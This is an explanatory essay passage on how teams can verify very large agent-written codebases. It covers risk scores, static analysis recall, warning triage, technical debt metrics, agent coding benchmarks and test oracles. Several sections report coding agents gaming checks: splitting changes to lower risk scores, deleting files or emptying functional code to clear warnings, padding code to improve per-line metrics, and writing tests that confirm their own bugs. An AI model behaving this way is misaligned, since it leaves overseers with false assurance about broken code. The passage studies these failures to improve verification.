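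Meta has found a partial substitute for an author's history. Its agents do many jobs from standard instructions called runbooks, such as one for removing unused code, and RADAR keeps a separate record for each. Before a runbook's changes can merge without human review, it must have gone 60 days with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. Meta also limits how many of a runbook's changes can merge this way each day. This works for jobs that agents repeat hundreds of times, but it is less useful for building a new product, where much of the work happens only once. The records also depend on people noticing when earlier changes went wrong, which is less likely if nobody reads the code.

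A capable agent could also learn to get low risk scores. If the agent sees the score and keeps editing until it falls, it may split a risky change into several harmless-looking ones or move the new code out of a file with a history of bugs. Some of these edits would improve the code, but the total risk could stay the same while more of it fell below the threshold for human review. A random sample drawn after the agent has finished is harder to evade, because the agent can't know which functions people will read.

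## What static analysis finds and misses

Most risk scores depend on records of past bugs, which a new agent-written codebase doesn't have. Static analysis needs none, because it applies rules to the code itself. It is also fast. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a tool called Zoncolan that checks more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on one 24-core server. A team can therefore check all of a million-line codebase every time an agent changes it. Dealing with the warnings takes more effort than running the analysis, and a lack of warnings can be hard to interpret.

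### Three ways to check code without running it

The simplest tools look for patterns that are usually mistakes. Java programmers, for example, can use a function called `checkNotNull` to stop a program when a value is missing:

```java
checkNotNull("uid was null", uid);
```

The function takes the value first and the error message second. The programmer swapped them here, so the program checks whether the message is missing, which it never is, and carries on even when the user ID is missing. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a rule that finds this mistake. Such rules need few resources and can be very accurate, but each finds only the mistake it was written to find. Kraishan's search for passwords in agents' pull requests used a rule of this kind.

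Other faults are spread over several functions, so some tools track how data moves through a program. In taint analysis, the tool follows untrusted data from where it enters the program and warns if it reaches a dangerous operation without first passing through code that makes it safe. Suppose the shop's search page contains these lines:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT price FROM items WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
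db.execute(query)
```

A customer could type a quotation mark followed by a database command, and the database might run it. The tool starts at the first line, which reads what the customer typed, and follows the text through `query` to `db.execute`. It needs one list of functions that bring in untrusted data and another of dangerous functions. If `db.execute` is missing from the second list, the tool gives no warning.

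Following every path through a large program would take too long. Zoncolan and Infer, another Facebook tool, instead summarise each function once, for example as "returns text the user controls if its input does", and reuse the summary wherever other code calls the function. In the encryption library OpenSSL, Infer found a possible crash by tracing a missing value along a 61-step path that a reviewer reading one file would probably not follow.

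Finally, some languages have rules strict enough for the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, to reject a whole class of error. Rust is the best-known recent example:

```rust
let mut prices = vec![100, 250];
let first = &prices[0];
prices.push(80);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line makes `first` refer to the memory that holds the first price. Adding another price may force the program to move the list and free the old memory, so the last line could read memory that now holds something else. Rust forbids changing a list while a reference to part of it is still in use, so the compiler rejects the program. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent code.

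### Proof and search

If the Rust compiler accepts a program, that proves the ordinary code in it can't use freed memory, no matter how long the program is or who wrote it. The tradeoff is that the compiler also rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

Rust's guarantee covers only certain errors, mainly in the use of memory, so a Rust program can still charge a customer the wrong price. Programmers can also mark sections of code as `unsafe`, which lets them do things the compiler can't check. An error there can break the guarantee for the rest of the program. This risk applies to rewrites that contain unsafe code, such as Bun's.

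Most tools search for bugs instead of proving that there are none. Facebook's RacerD, a part of Infer, looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Its developers first aimed to prove programs free of races, but gave that up when the company's Android engineers needed a usable tool sooner. They instead proved that, under certain assumptions, a theoretical version of the tool reports only real races. This proof is a reason to believe RacerD's warnings, but it doesn't show that code without warnings is free of races.

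RacerD was still very useful. Developers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it reported in the year to March 2018. Over the same period, Facebook observed only three Android data races that RacerD had missed, all because of errors in the tool itself. But a race can go unnoticed for years, so the true number of misses may be higher.

Preventing a class of bug can make searching for it unnecessary. Zoncolan's developers reviewed a list of serious past vulnerabilities to see which ones a tool could have caught, and found that the programming language or a secure framework already prevented most of them from recurring.

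### How many known bugs the tools find

Researchers measure a tool's recall, the share of bugs it finds, by running it on code with known bugs. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three widely used tools on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. The tools found 4.5% of them, or about 27, according to *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019). The main reason for the low figure, according to *Neural Bug Finding* (2019), is that there are many bug patterns and experts have to write and tune a separate detector for each.

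Making a tool more sensitive doesn't solve this. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* tested SpotBugs, one of the three tools, on bugs that developers had fixed by changing a single statement. With every warning switched on, SpotBugs located about 12% of them and reported more than 200 million possible bugs. The 12% is too high, because it counts any warning on the right line, even one about a different problem.

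Known bugs are also a biased sample, because many of them survived whatever tools the projects already used, and developers never record the bugs that a tool catches as they type. The results are therefore a fair guide to what static analysis would add to a mature project, but they may understate what it catches in new code.

Results for security vulnerabilities are somewhat better but vary widely. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) summarises an experiment in which six tools for C found between 20% and 53% of 192 known vulnerabilities. In *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026), CodeQL, a widely used tool that can do taint analysis, found 22% of a set of new vulnerabilities. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that static analysis found 14% to 25% of vulnerabilities in software that runs AI agents,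 because the standard rules were mostly for web and backend code.

Newer hybrids use a language model to supply some of the knowledge the rules lack. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such systems, KNighter and RepoAudit, with older tools and general coding agents on 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities. KNighter has a model write new rules from past bug fixes, and RepoAudit has a model trace data through the program. The table gives their results with GPT-5.4, the newer of the two models tested with each.

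| Method | Memory leaks found (of 50) | Uses of freed memory found (of 25) | Uses of a missing value found (of 35) | Total warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 | 0 | 12 | 1,131 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| KNighter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 78 |
| Codex | 34 | 10 | 22 | 163 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 9 | 16 | 244 |

The general agents did far better than the specialised hybrids. Their training may have helped somewhat, since the vulnerabilities were already public. But much of the gap arises because large projects have their own functions for reserving and freeing memory, and a tool can't report a leak if it doesn't recognise the function that reserved the memory. When Li and colleagues gave CodeQL a complete list of these functions, it found 28 of the 50 leaks instead of 3.

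The agents could miss such functions too. In one case, neither Codex nor Claude Code identified the function that reserved the memory, probably because the file had more than 17,000 lines. The vulnerabilities they missed tended to be in larger files, which suggests they may do worse on very large codebases.

IRIS, a hybrid in which a language model identifies the sources of untrusted data and the dangerous functions for CodeQL, found 55 vulnerabilities in Java code, compared with 27 for CodeQL alone, according to *Less Is More* (2026). *QLCoder* (2025) describes a system in which the model writes the whole CodeQL query. It succeeded on 31 of 48 cases where an attacker could reach files outside the permitted folder, but on only one of five cases of faulty access control or missing or incorrect authorisation. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference makes sense because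 attackers reach forbidden files in similar ways in many programs, while access rules, such as who may see a customer's order, differ from program to program.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects of this project-specific kind in pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a project's own rules, such as a rule that data-storage code must not depend on web-page code. Nine free tools with standard settings found eight of the 31. A commercial checker sold by Wynter's company found all 31, but it had been given each project's rules in advance, including the types of rule that the defects broke.

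### Why developers fixed some warnings and ignored others

Google first ran a tool called FindBugs over its whole codebase every night and listed the results on a web page, which few engineers visited. In 2009 it set aside a week for hundreds of engineers to work through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 44% of them, and fixed only 640, or 16%. Many of the warnings pointed to real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

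Facebook had a similar experience with Infer. The team ran it overnight on the Android app and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers best placed to fix them. Almost nobody fixed them, though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for acting less often on warnings about old code than on comments about new changes. To deal with a warning about old code, they had to drop their current task and work out what the code did. It was also often unclear who should fix it, whereas a comment on a new change reached the person who had just written it. Bugs in old code may also matter less. Google's engineers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already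 in the codebase, because testing and review had probably caught the worst ones already.

Google's later system, *Tricorder* (Sadowski and Soederberg, 2015), shows warnings during code review. It aims for at most 10% "effective" false positives, which include correct warnings that developers don't act on. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning, and the team disables a check if too many people find it unhelpful. By January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day, and reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times.

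This limit makes warnings worth reading, but it also excludes checks that would find serious bugs while raising more false alarms. To manage that trade-off, Zoncolan sends doubtful warnings to security engineers and only the most reliable ones straight to developers. Facebook found 43.3% of its severe security bugs with Zoncolan, more than with either manual security reviews or reports from outside researchers. That percentage counts only bugs that were found by some method, so it doesn't measure the share of all severe security bugs that Zoncolan catches.

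### The cost of checking 10,000 warnings

Checking 10,000 warnings on a million lines of code takes 833 hours at five minutes each, but each warning may take longer. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed five developers and reviewers at the Chinese company Tencent, who estimated 10 to 20 minutes per warning. At that rate, checking all 10,000 would take between 1,667 and 3,333 hours, which could exceed the 2,500 hours needed to read all the code.

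More than 90% of the warnings at Tencent were false, counting those that Du and colleagues left out of their tests because the records were incomplete. They tried several ways of using language models to filter out false warnings. In the best method, static analysis works out the conditions for reaching the suspected bug, and a model checks whether those conditions can all be true at once. The table applies their results for two models to 10,000 warnings, assuming that 1,000 are real.

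| Filter | Real bugs kept | False alarms kept | Checking time at 10 minutes each | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,667 hours | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | 880 | 540 | 237 hours | $1,200 |
| GPT-4o | 750 | 180 | 155 hours | $200 |

Either filter saves more than 1,400 hours of work but discards between 120 and 250 real bugs. Newer models may well discard fewer. The test covered 433 warnings about three common types of bug, so the rates could differ for other types. A team can estimate how many real bugs its own filter discards by having people check a random sample of the warnings the model dismissed. For the Claude filter, checking 300 dismissed warnings would take 50 hours, and the sample should contain about four real bugs.

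An agent could also fix the warnings, which would remove some of the obstacles that Google and Facebook met. It can work through an overnight list without interrupting anyone, and nobody has to find the original author. But the agent may act on warnings that a person would rightly have ignored.

### When agents try to clear every warning

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured what happens when models write code to satisfy an analyser. In one method, Semgrep checked the program after each new line. If it raised a warning, the software deleted the code from that line onwards, passed the warning to the model and had it continue. On tasks chosen because they tend to trigger warnings, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced these results:

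| Share of programs that | Without warnings as feedback | With warnings as feedback |
|---|---|---|
| work and trigger no warning | 10.0% | 57.1% |
| work and are secure | 52.5% | 64.4% |

The share of working programs without warnings rose by 47 percentage points, but the share that were also secure rose by only 12. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code, without an analyser, did almost as well, at 63.5%. Lunghi and colleagues tested four ways of using an analyser's warnings with each of three models, making 12 comparisons. Working programs without warnings became significantly more common in all 12, but working, secure programs did so in only two.

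Another language model judged whether the programs were secure. This is hard to decide, and two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33, so the security figures are rough. But the judging model agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other, and its verdicts are still better evidence than a count from the tool that guided the first model.

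Models also broke correct code to clear a warning. In a set of web server tasks, the instructions required each server to accept connections from outside its container, the isolated environment in which it ran. A Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this, which was a false alarm in these tasks. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions said to put the task before the warning, and this left the servers unreachable from outside their containers.

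An agent can also get rid of a warning by deleting the code. In Wynter's experiment, each Claude model worked on the pull requests with planted defects 125 times in each set-up. The table counts the runs in which the model removed the defects by deleting or emptying a new file, or by undoing a renaming that was the pull request's whole purpose. These runs lost the feature that the pull request was meant to add.

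| Model | General instruction to fix problems | Instruction to fix the checker's findings | Same, but the checker also reports deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The models almost entirely stopped deleting files when deletions were reported as problems. With the full set of findings, more runs repaired the defects, compiled and kept the feature: 69% of Haiku's instead of 26%, 90% of Sonnet's instead of 46%, and 93% of Fable's instead of 45%. But across all the set-ups, 21 Python repairs kept the file and removed only its functional code, which the deletion check couldn't detect.

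An incomplete warning can also mislead an agent. In one planted defect, a function required a new value that four of its calls didn't supply, and the checker reported only one of those calls. Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of five runs with the checker, but repaired the defect in every run without it.

Agents can also add a comment or setting that suppresses a warning, which is sometimes the right response. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that judges whether a warning is true, then fixes the code or suppresses the warning. In the paper's example of a false alarm, the analysis tool advised deleting a variable that appeared unused, but deleting it would have broken the program. Little evidence exists on how often agents suppress warnings when they should have fixed the code.

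Some automatic repair systems don't check whether a program still works after they change it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists one by Islam and colleagues that runs for up to five rounds, relies only on the analysis tools that guide it to decide whether to accept a change, and did not measure whether the code was still correct.

### What no warnings means at a million lines

A pass from a tool that searches for patterns can be almost no evidence that code is secure. In another of Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, which includes many weaknesses that have no recognisable pattern, 62% of DeepSeek's working programs failed a security test. Of the programs that two analysers passed, about 61.5% still failed. A pass is no more informative for a larger program, and it is less informative when an agent has edited the code until the warnings disappeared.

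Warning counts are also difficult to compare. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) points out that they partly reflect the amount of code, so they need to be divided by its length. But an agent can lower the number of warnings per thousand lines by writing longer code, without fixing anything.

Taint analysis can support a stronger conclusion, but only about the data sources and dangerous operations on its lists. Agents may have written hundreds of new functions that belong on those lists. People can check the lists with much less work than reading the code, and CodeQL's improvement from finding 3 leaks to finding 28 suggests that the check is worth doing.

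A check stays useful on code of any size if it rejects every violation of a precise rule. When the agents in Wynter's study repaired Rust code without a compiler, 34 of the 263 repairs that had seemed successful didn't compile. Some called functions that don't exist, and others broke Rust's rules for sharing data safely. The compiler would catch the same errors in a million lines of code, and nobody would have to sort real warnings from false ones.

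Teams can make some of their own rules work this way. In the shop example, they could let only one module change prices in the database and have it clear the cache every time. If the module kept its database access private, a second agent's bulk update would have to go through the module to compile, so the stale price would never appear. An agent could still get around this by opening its own connection to the database, or get around Rust's checks by marking code `unsafe`. But people can search for these workarounds, suppressed warnings, and changes to the rules, and read those few places instead of the whole codebase.

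## Whether technical debt metrics measure quality

Technical debt metrics combine line-level static analysis warnings with other measurements to produce a few numbers meant to show how hard the whole codebase will be to change. The programmer Ward Cunningham coined the term in 1992, when he compared shipping code that isn't quite right to borrowing money, with interest to pay on every later change. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Besker and colleagues in which the interest took up 23% of developers' time.

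Technical debt metrics can be calculated for a million lines of code with very little computation. They are useful only if code with a bad score breaks more often or takes longer to change.

### What the common measures count

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent routes through a function, which is usually the number of decisions in it plus one. This code from the shop makes two decisions, so its complexity is 3:

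```python
if customer.is_member:
    price = price * 0.9
if item.on_sale:
    price = price - 5
```

If the second `if` were inside the first, so that only members got the sale discount, the complexity would still be 3, although the code would be slightly harder to follow. SonarQube, a widely used code quality tool, reports "cognitive complexity" instead, which adds a point for each level of nesting. It gives the code above a score of 2 and the nested version a score of 3.

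Duplication is the share of lines that repeat other lines. According to *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), SonarQube usually counts code as duplicated only when at least ten statements in a row, or 100 words and symbols, are repeated. Two price lookups that do the same job in different ways therefore don't count as duplication.

Coupling measures how much the parts of a program depend on each other. One version, called instability, is

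I = Ce / (Ca + Ce)

where Ce counts the outside parts that a package uses and Ca counts the outside parts that use it. If the shop's pricing package uses two others and eight use it, its instability is 2/10, or 0.2. A stable package that depends on an unstable one is an "architectural smell", because changes to the unstable package may force changes in the stable one. Another is a cyclic dependency, in which two packages each need the other. A "code smell" is a similar warning sign on a smaller scale, such as a very long function.

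### How a tool turns violations into hours

SonarQube also combines rule violations into a single percentage:

debt ratio = estimated repair time / estimated development time

The people who write the rules set the repair times. Some rules have a fixed time, and others add time for worse violations. For an overly complex Java function, SonarQube estimates five minutes plus one minute for each point of cognitive complexity above 15. A function that scores 45 counts as 35 minutes of debt, whether it formats a receipt or calculates tax.

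SonarQube by default estimates development time at 30 minutes per line. Suppose a million-line codebase has 10,000 violations that each take 15 minutes to fix. The repairs would take 2,500 hours and the development estimate is 500,000 hours, so the debt ratio is 0.5%. SonarQube's top grade covers ratios up to 5%, which for this codebase would be 25,000 hours of repairs.

Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2020) checked the estimated repair times by having 81 junior developers fix violations in 21 open-source Java projects. The estimates were inaccurate and usually too high.

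The development estimate means even less for agent-written code, since the agents that rewrote Bun produced about a million lines in eleven days. The debt ratio, like the number of warnings per thousand lines, also falls if an agent pads its code.

### Do the measures predict effort or defects?

A debt metric, like a risk score, can seem to predict problems when it mostly measures file size, because longer files have more problems and more code smells.

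In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013) tested whether code smells increase the time developers spend on maintenance. They hired six professional developers to change four Java systems that did the same job but came from different companies. Software recorded how long each developer spent on each of 298 files. After the researchers adjusted for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 smells studied was associated with significantly more effort, and one was associated with less. Six developers are too few to rule out small effects, but the study measured working time directly, which is rare.

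*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) reached a much more alarming conclusion from 39 commercial codebases. It used CodeHealth, which scores files from 1 to 10 based on code smells such as deep nesting. Files scoring below 4 had 15 times as many defects as files scoring 9 or above, and resolving an issue in the low-scoring files took 124% longer on average. Low-scoring files also tend to be longer, so size may explain part of both gaps. Tornhill and Borg have both worked for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth.

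The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because one tested individual smells and the other a combined score. CodeHealth also seems to capture what people mean by maintainable code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Hagatulah and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeHealth matched human ratings better than competing metrics or the average individual expert did, although this result also comes from CodeScene's researchers. But it is hard to show that such a score adds much information beyond a line count.

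The tools also disagree about which files are bad. *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (Lefever, Cai and colleagues, 2021) compared several tools on ten projects and found very different results even for basic measures such as size and complexity. Once the researchers adjusted for file size, the tools' lists of the worst files barely overlapped. If a team asks an agent to clean up the hundred worst files, the files it changes could therefore depend on which tool the team uses.

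Researchers can avoid the metrics altogether by timing how long people take to extend a piece of code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports such an experiment with 151 participants, most of them professionals. In the first phase, people added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants extended that code without AI and without knowing how it had been written. They took about as long whether or not the original code had been written with AI, and the quality of their own code did not differ significantly. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out the design in advance, which made it harder to choose a measure afterwards to suit the results.

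This is good evidence that help from an AI assistant doesn't necessarily make code harder for the next developer to work with. But a person was in charge of each piece of code and the application was small, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with a large system that agents had built on their own.

### What the measures show in agents' code

Two studies used difference-in-differences to study how codebases changed when projects adopted agents. He et al. compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted various agents with 77 that showed no sign of using them.

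| Study | Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Cognitive complexity | +42% |
| He and colleagues | Static analysis warnings | +30% |
| He and colleagues | Share of lines duplicated | +7% (not significant) |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Lines of code | +12.8% |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Architectural smells | +1.1% (not significant) |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Smells per thousand lines | −6.7% |

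The number of smells hardly changed in the last row. Their density fell because the projects had more code, which makes the design look improved. Similarly, Kraishan's measure of churn per 100 lines favoured Claude Code because its changes were so long. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend tracking raw counts as well as densities.

The Cursor results also depend on codebase size. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of each codebase, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside each package while respecting the boundaries between packages, but nobody has tested this. Their smell count is also too imprecise to rule out a rise of up to 11%, and their analysis covers only six months after adoption, in projects whose structure people had already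 established.

The small change in duplication may reflect the limits of the detector more than the code itself. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) looked for new functions that did the same job as existing ones, even if the text differed. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that have similar purposes. For each of 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, they recorded the score of the closest match between a new function and an existing one. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, although the two groups' code had similar cyclomatic complexity.

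The scores don't mean that 29% of the agents' code was redundant. The paper also doesn't explain how it scored pull requests that added no functions. If these counted as zero, agents could score higher just by adding functions more often.

Huang and colleagues then used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on a larger set of Python projects. Comments on agents' changes showed less anger and disgust than comments on people's changes, and more joy and neutral language, but also more sadness. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful. But many comments on agents' changes are commands to the agent, which tend to sound neutral, so the tone is weak evidence that reviewers missed the duplication.

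Agents may duplicate code even when they know about the original. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents added features over many turns to a codebase that included their own earlier work. They almost always found the relevant code they had written, but the rate at which they reused it fell from 83.9% to 69.1%, a decline that better search tools alone would not fix.

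In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis before and after each of 302,579 commits by five AI tools. They found 484,366 new issues, 89.3% of them code smells, though 91% of the commits introduced no new issues. The commits removed slightly more smells than they added, 439,817 against 432,748, but they added about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed.

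Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% remained at the end of the study. The share was about the same for issues over nine months old as for those under three months old, which suggests that developers remove most issues early or leave them for a long time. The study has no human commits for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have left less debt.

### When agents build on their own work

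These projects all contained human code that agents could imitate. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents start with an empty folder. They build 36 programs in three to eight steps each, extending their own code to meet new requirements at every step. They never see the tests.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function gets a mass:

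mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 in total, so erosion is 50%.

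Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240, copying the same two branches for each of seven options. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories written mostly by people, and erosion rose over time in 53% of them. The table compares their averages with some later results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. A step counts as solved only if the program passes every test for that step and all earlier ones.

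| Code | Steps solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | | 0.34 | 0.19 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

At its higher setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote code that was less verbose than the average human repository, so verbosity no longer reliably distinguishes agents' code from people's. Erosion is still well above the human average for all these models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the benchmark's programs are small and new, and a small command-line tool may naturally have much of its logic in one function.

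Orlanski and colleagues also told agents to avoid a list of bad habits. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, better than the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But it solved 18 of the 196 steps, down from 29. The number of steps solved by the other two models tested fell less or not at all, so some of GPT-5.5's drop may be chance. Still, someone judging GPT-5.5 by its debt metrics alone would have preferred the version that solved fewer steps.

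An agent could also improve its erosion score without making the code clearer. If it split the function with a complexity of 20 into two functions that each scored 10, erosion would drop to zero, even if nobody could understand either function without the other.

### Does messy code slow agents down?

Technical debt might matter less if agents do the maintenance, because an agent can read a 2,000-line function in seconds. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested this with six pairs of codebases. The two in each pair behaved the same, but one had far more violations of SonarQube's rules. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version.

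The agent did about equally well on both, passing 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they had little reason to want the pass rates to match.

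Individual tasks varied widely around the average, from 47% fewer tokens on the cleaner code to 44% more. Clean code helped most on tasks that involved several modules, where it saved 10.7% of tokens. It didn't help when the work was concentrated in one complex part of the program, partly because the clean-up had spread the logic over more places. In one of the best cases, the clean-up had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with clearly named helpers, and the agent used 35% fewer tokens because it could search for the right helper.

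Automated review also tends to use more tokens on messy code. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had a team of five agents review and repair 465 agent-written pull requests. Each additional CodeHealth point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model, so a typical healthy change (9.7) would take 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one (2.8). The association disappeared when they accounted for file size, so shorter files may explain the difference.

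Some evidence suggests that agents also make more mistakes in messy code, but it is strongest for weaker models. Borg and colleagues asked models to tidy short Python programs without changing the programs' behavior, then ran each program's tests. The table shows how often the tidied programs failed.

| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19% | 28% |
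| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

The differences for the last two could be due to chance, and they come from 1,000 programs instead of 5,000. Claude Code also made mostly cosmetic edits, such as renaming variables, which are unlikely to break anything. For the five smaller models, CodeHealth predicted which individual edits would fail barely better than guessing, with AUCs of about 0.55.

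So messy code makes a single task slightly more expensive for a capable agent and seems to cause few extra failures. Debt could do more harm over many tasks. If the shop has ten versions of the price lookup and an agent corrects a rounding error in one, the agent's tests can pass while the other nine stay wrong. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that found that inconsistent changes to duplicated code are a major source of defects. A test of one task on one part of the program would usually miss these defects.

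Long-running projects give some indication of how technical debt affects later work. In He and colleagues' data, the initial surge in output after adopting Cursor faded after two months. They estimate that a codebase that becomes 10% more complex gains about 7% fewer lines the following month. This suggests slower work, though fewer new lines can also mean better code. On SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a step more than doubled from the first step to the last, but the programs also grew, so it isn't clear how much of the increase was due to poor structure.

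Agents can also reduce technical debt, and OpenAI routinely uses them to do so in one of its codebases. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on rewriting the collaboration code of a real document editor, which had crashed repeatedly after launch. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, compared with 89 and 96 for two senior engineers, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. This is only one system, but it suggests that a large redesign may now be practical when the old code becomes a problem. The team would then need to check that the new code still did everything users relied on, which no debt metric measures.

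## Evidence from running the code: tests, proofs and production data

The most direct way to find out whether a program works is to run it. A computer can run thousands of tests on every change without anyone reading the code first. But each test needs a way to determine whether the result is right, which programmers call a test oracle.

Suppose the shop lets customers pay in instalments. It asks an agent for a function that splits a price, in cents, into `n` equal payments, and the agent writes:

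```python
def split(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

The `//` sign divides and drops the remainder. A price of 300 in three payments gives 100, 100 and 100, which is right. A price of 100 gives 33, 33 and 33, so the shop loses a cent. To catch this, a test has to use a price that doesn't divide evenly by three, and its oracle has to flag the result as wrong.

### Where the right answer comes from

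In an example test, someone writes down an input and the expected answer:

```python
assert split(300, 3) == [100, 100, 100]
```

The faulty function passes. A person might also try 100, but an agent that believes rounding down is correct could write `[33, 33, 33]` as the expected answer, and the test would then pass the faulty function and fail a corrected one. Osmani (2026) warns in *Agentic Verification* that agents make up examples that succeed by their own logic.

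Osmani's first choice is the end-to-end test, which uses the running program as a customer would, by signing up, adding an item to the basket, checking out and reaching the confirmation page. It can reveal that the parts don't fit together, but it is slower than a test of one function and more likely to fail for unrelated reasons. It also needs a good oracle, because a test that only checks that the confirmation page appears will miss the lost cent.

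In a property test, a person states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break it. Here, the payments must add up to the price:

```python
@given(integers(0, 1_000_000), integers(1, 36))
def test_payments_add_up(total, n):
    assert sum(split(total, n)) == total
```

The tool soon finds a failure and reduces it to a simple case, such as one cent split into two payments. Nobody has to work out the right answer for any particular price. Other rules suit many programs. For example, decoding an encoded value should return the original, and retrying an operation should have no further effect.

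The agent can now correct the function:

```python
def split(total, n):
    share = total // n
    extra = total % n
    return [share + 1 if i < extra else share for i in range(n)]
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder, and the function adds one cent to that many payments, so 100 becomes 34, 33 and 33.

A differential test uses another program's output as the expected result. If the shop is replacing an old system, it can send the same prices to both versions and compare the results. Builders of a new C compiler can do the same with GCC, an established one. If the old system puts the extra cent last and returns 33, 33 and 34, someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends using random inputs or a sample of real requests, and keeping a list of approved differences. The method works well for rewrites,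 but it preserves any bug the old system already had.

Fuzzing also generates large numbers of inputs, often by altering earlier ones to reach new parts of the program. It usually checks only whether the program crashes. A fuzzer would find the division by zero that crashes `split(100, 0)`, but it wouldn't detect a missing cent.

### How good are the tests?

An agent can write 10,000 tests in an afternoon, so a team also needs a way to judge tests that nobody has read. The most common measure is coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. Line coverage is 100% for the example test with 300, because it runs every line of the corrected function. It would still be 100% if the test called the function without checking the result.

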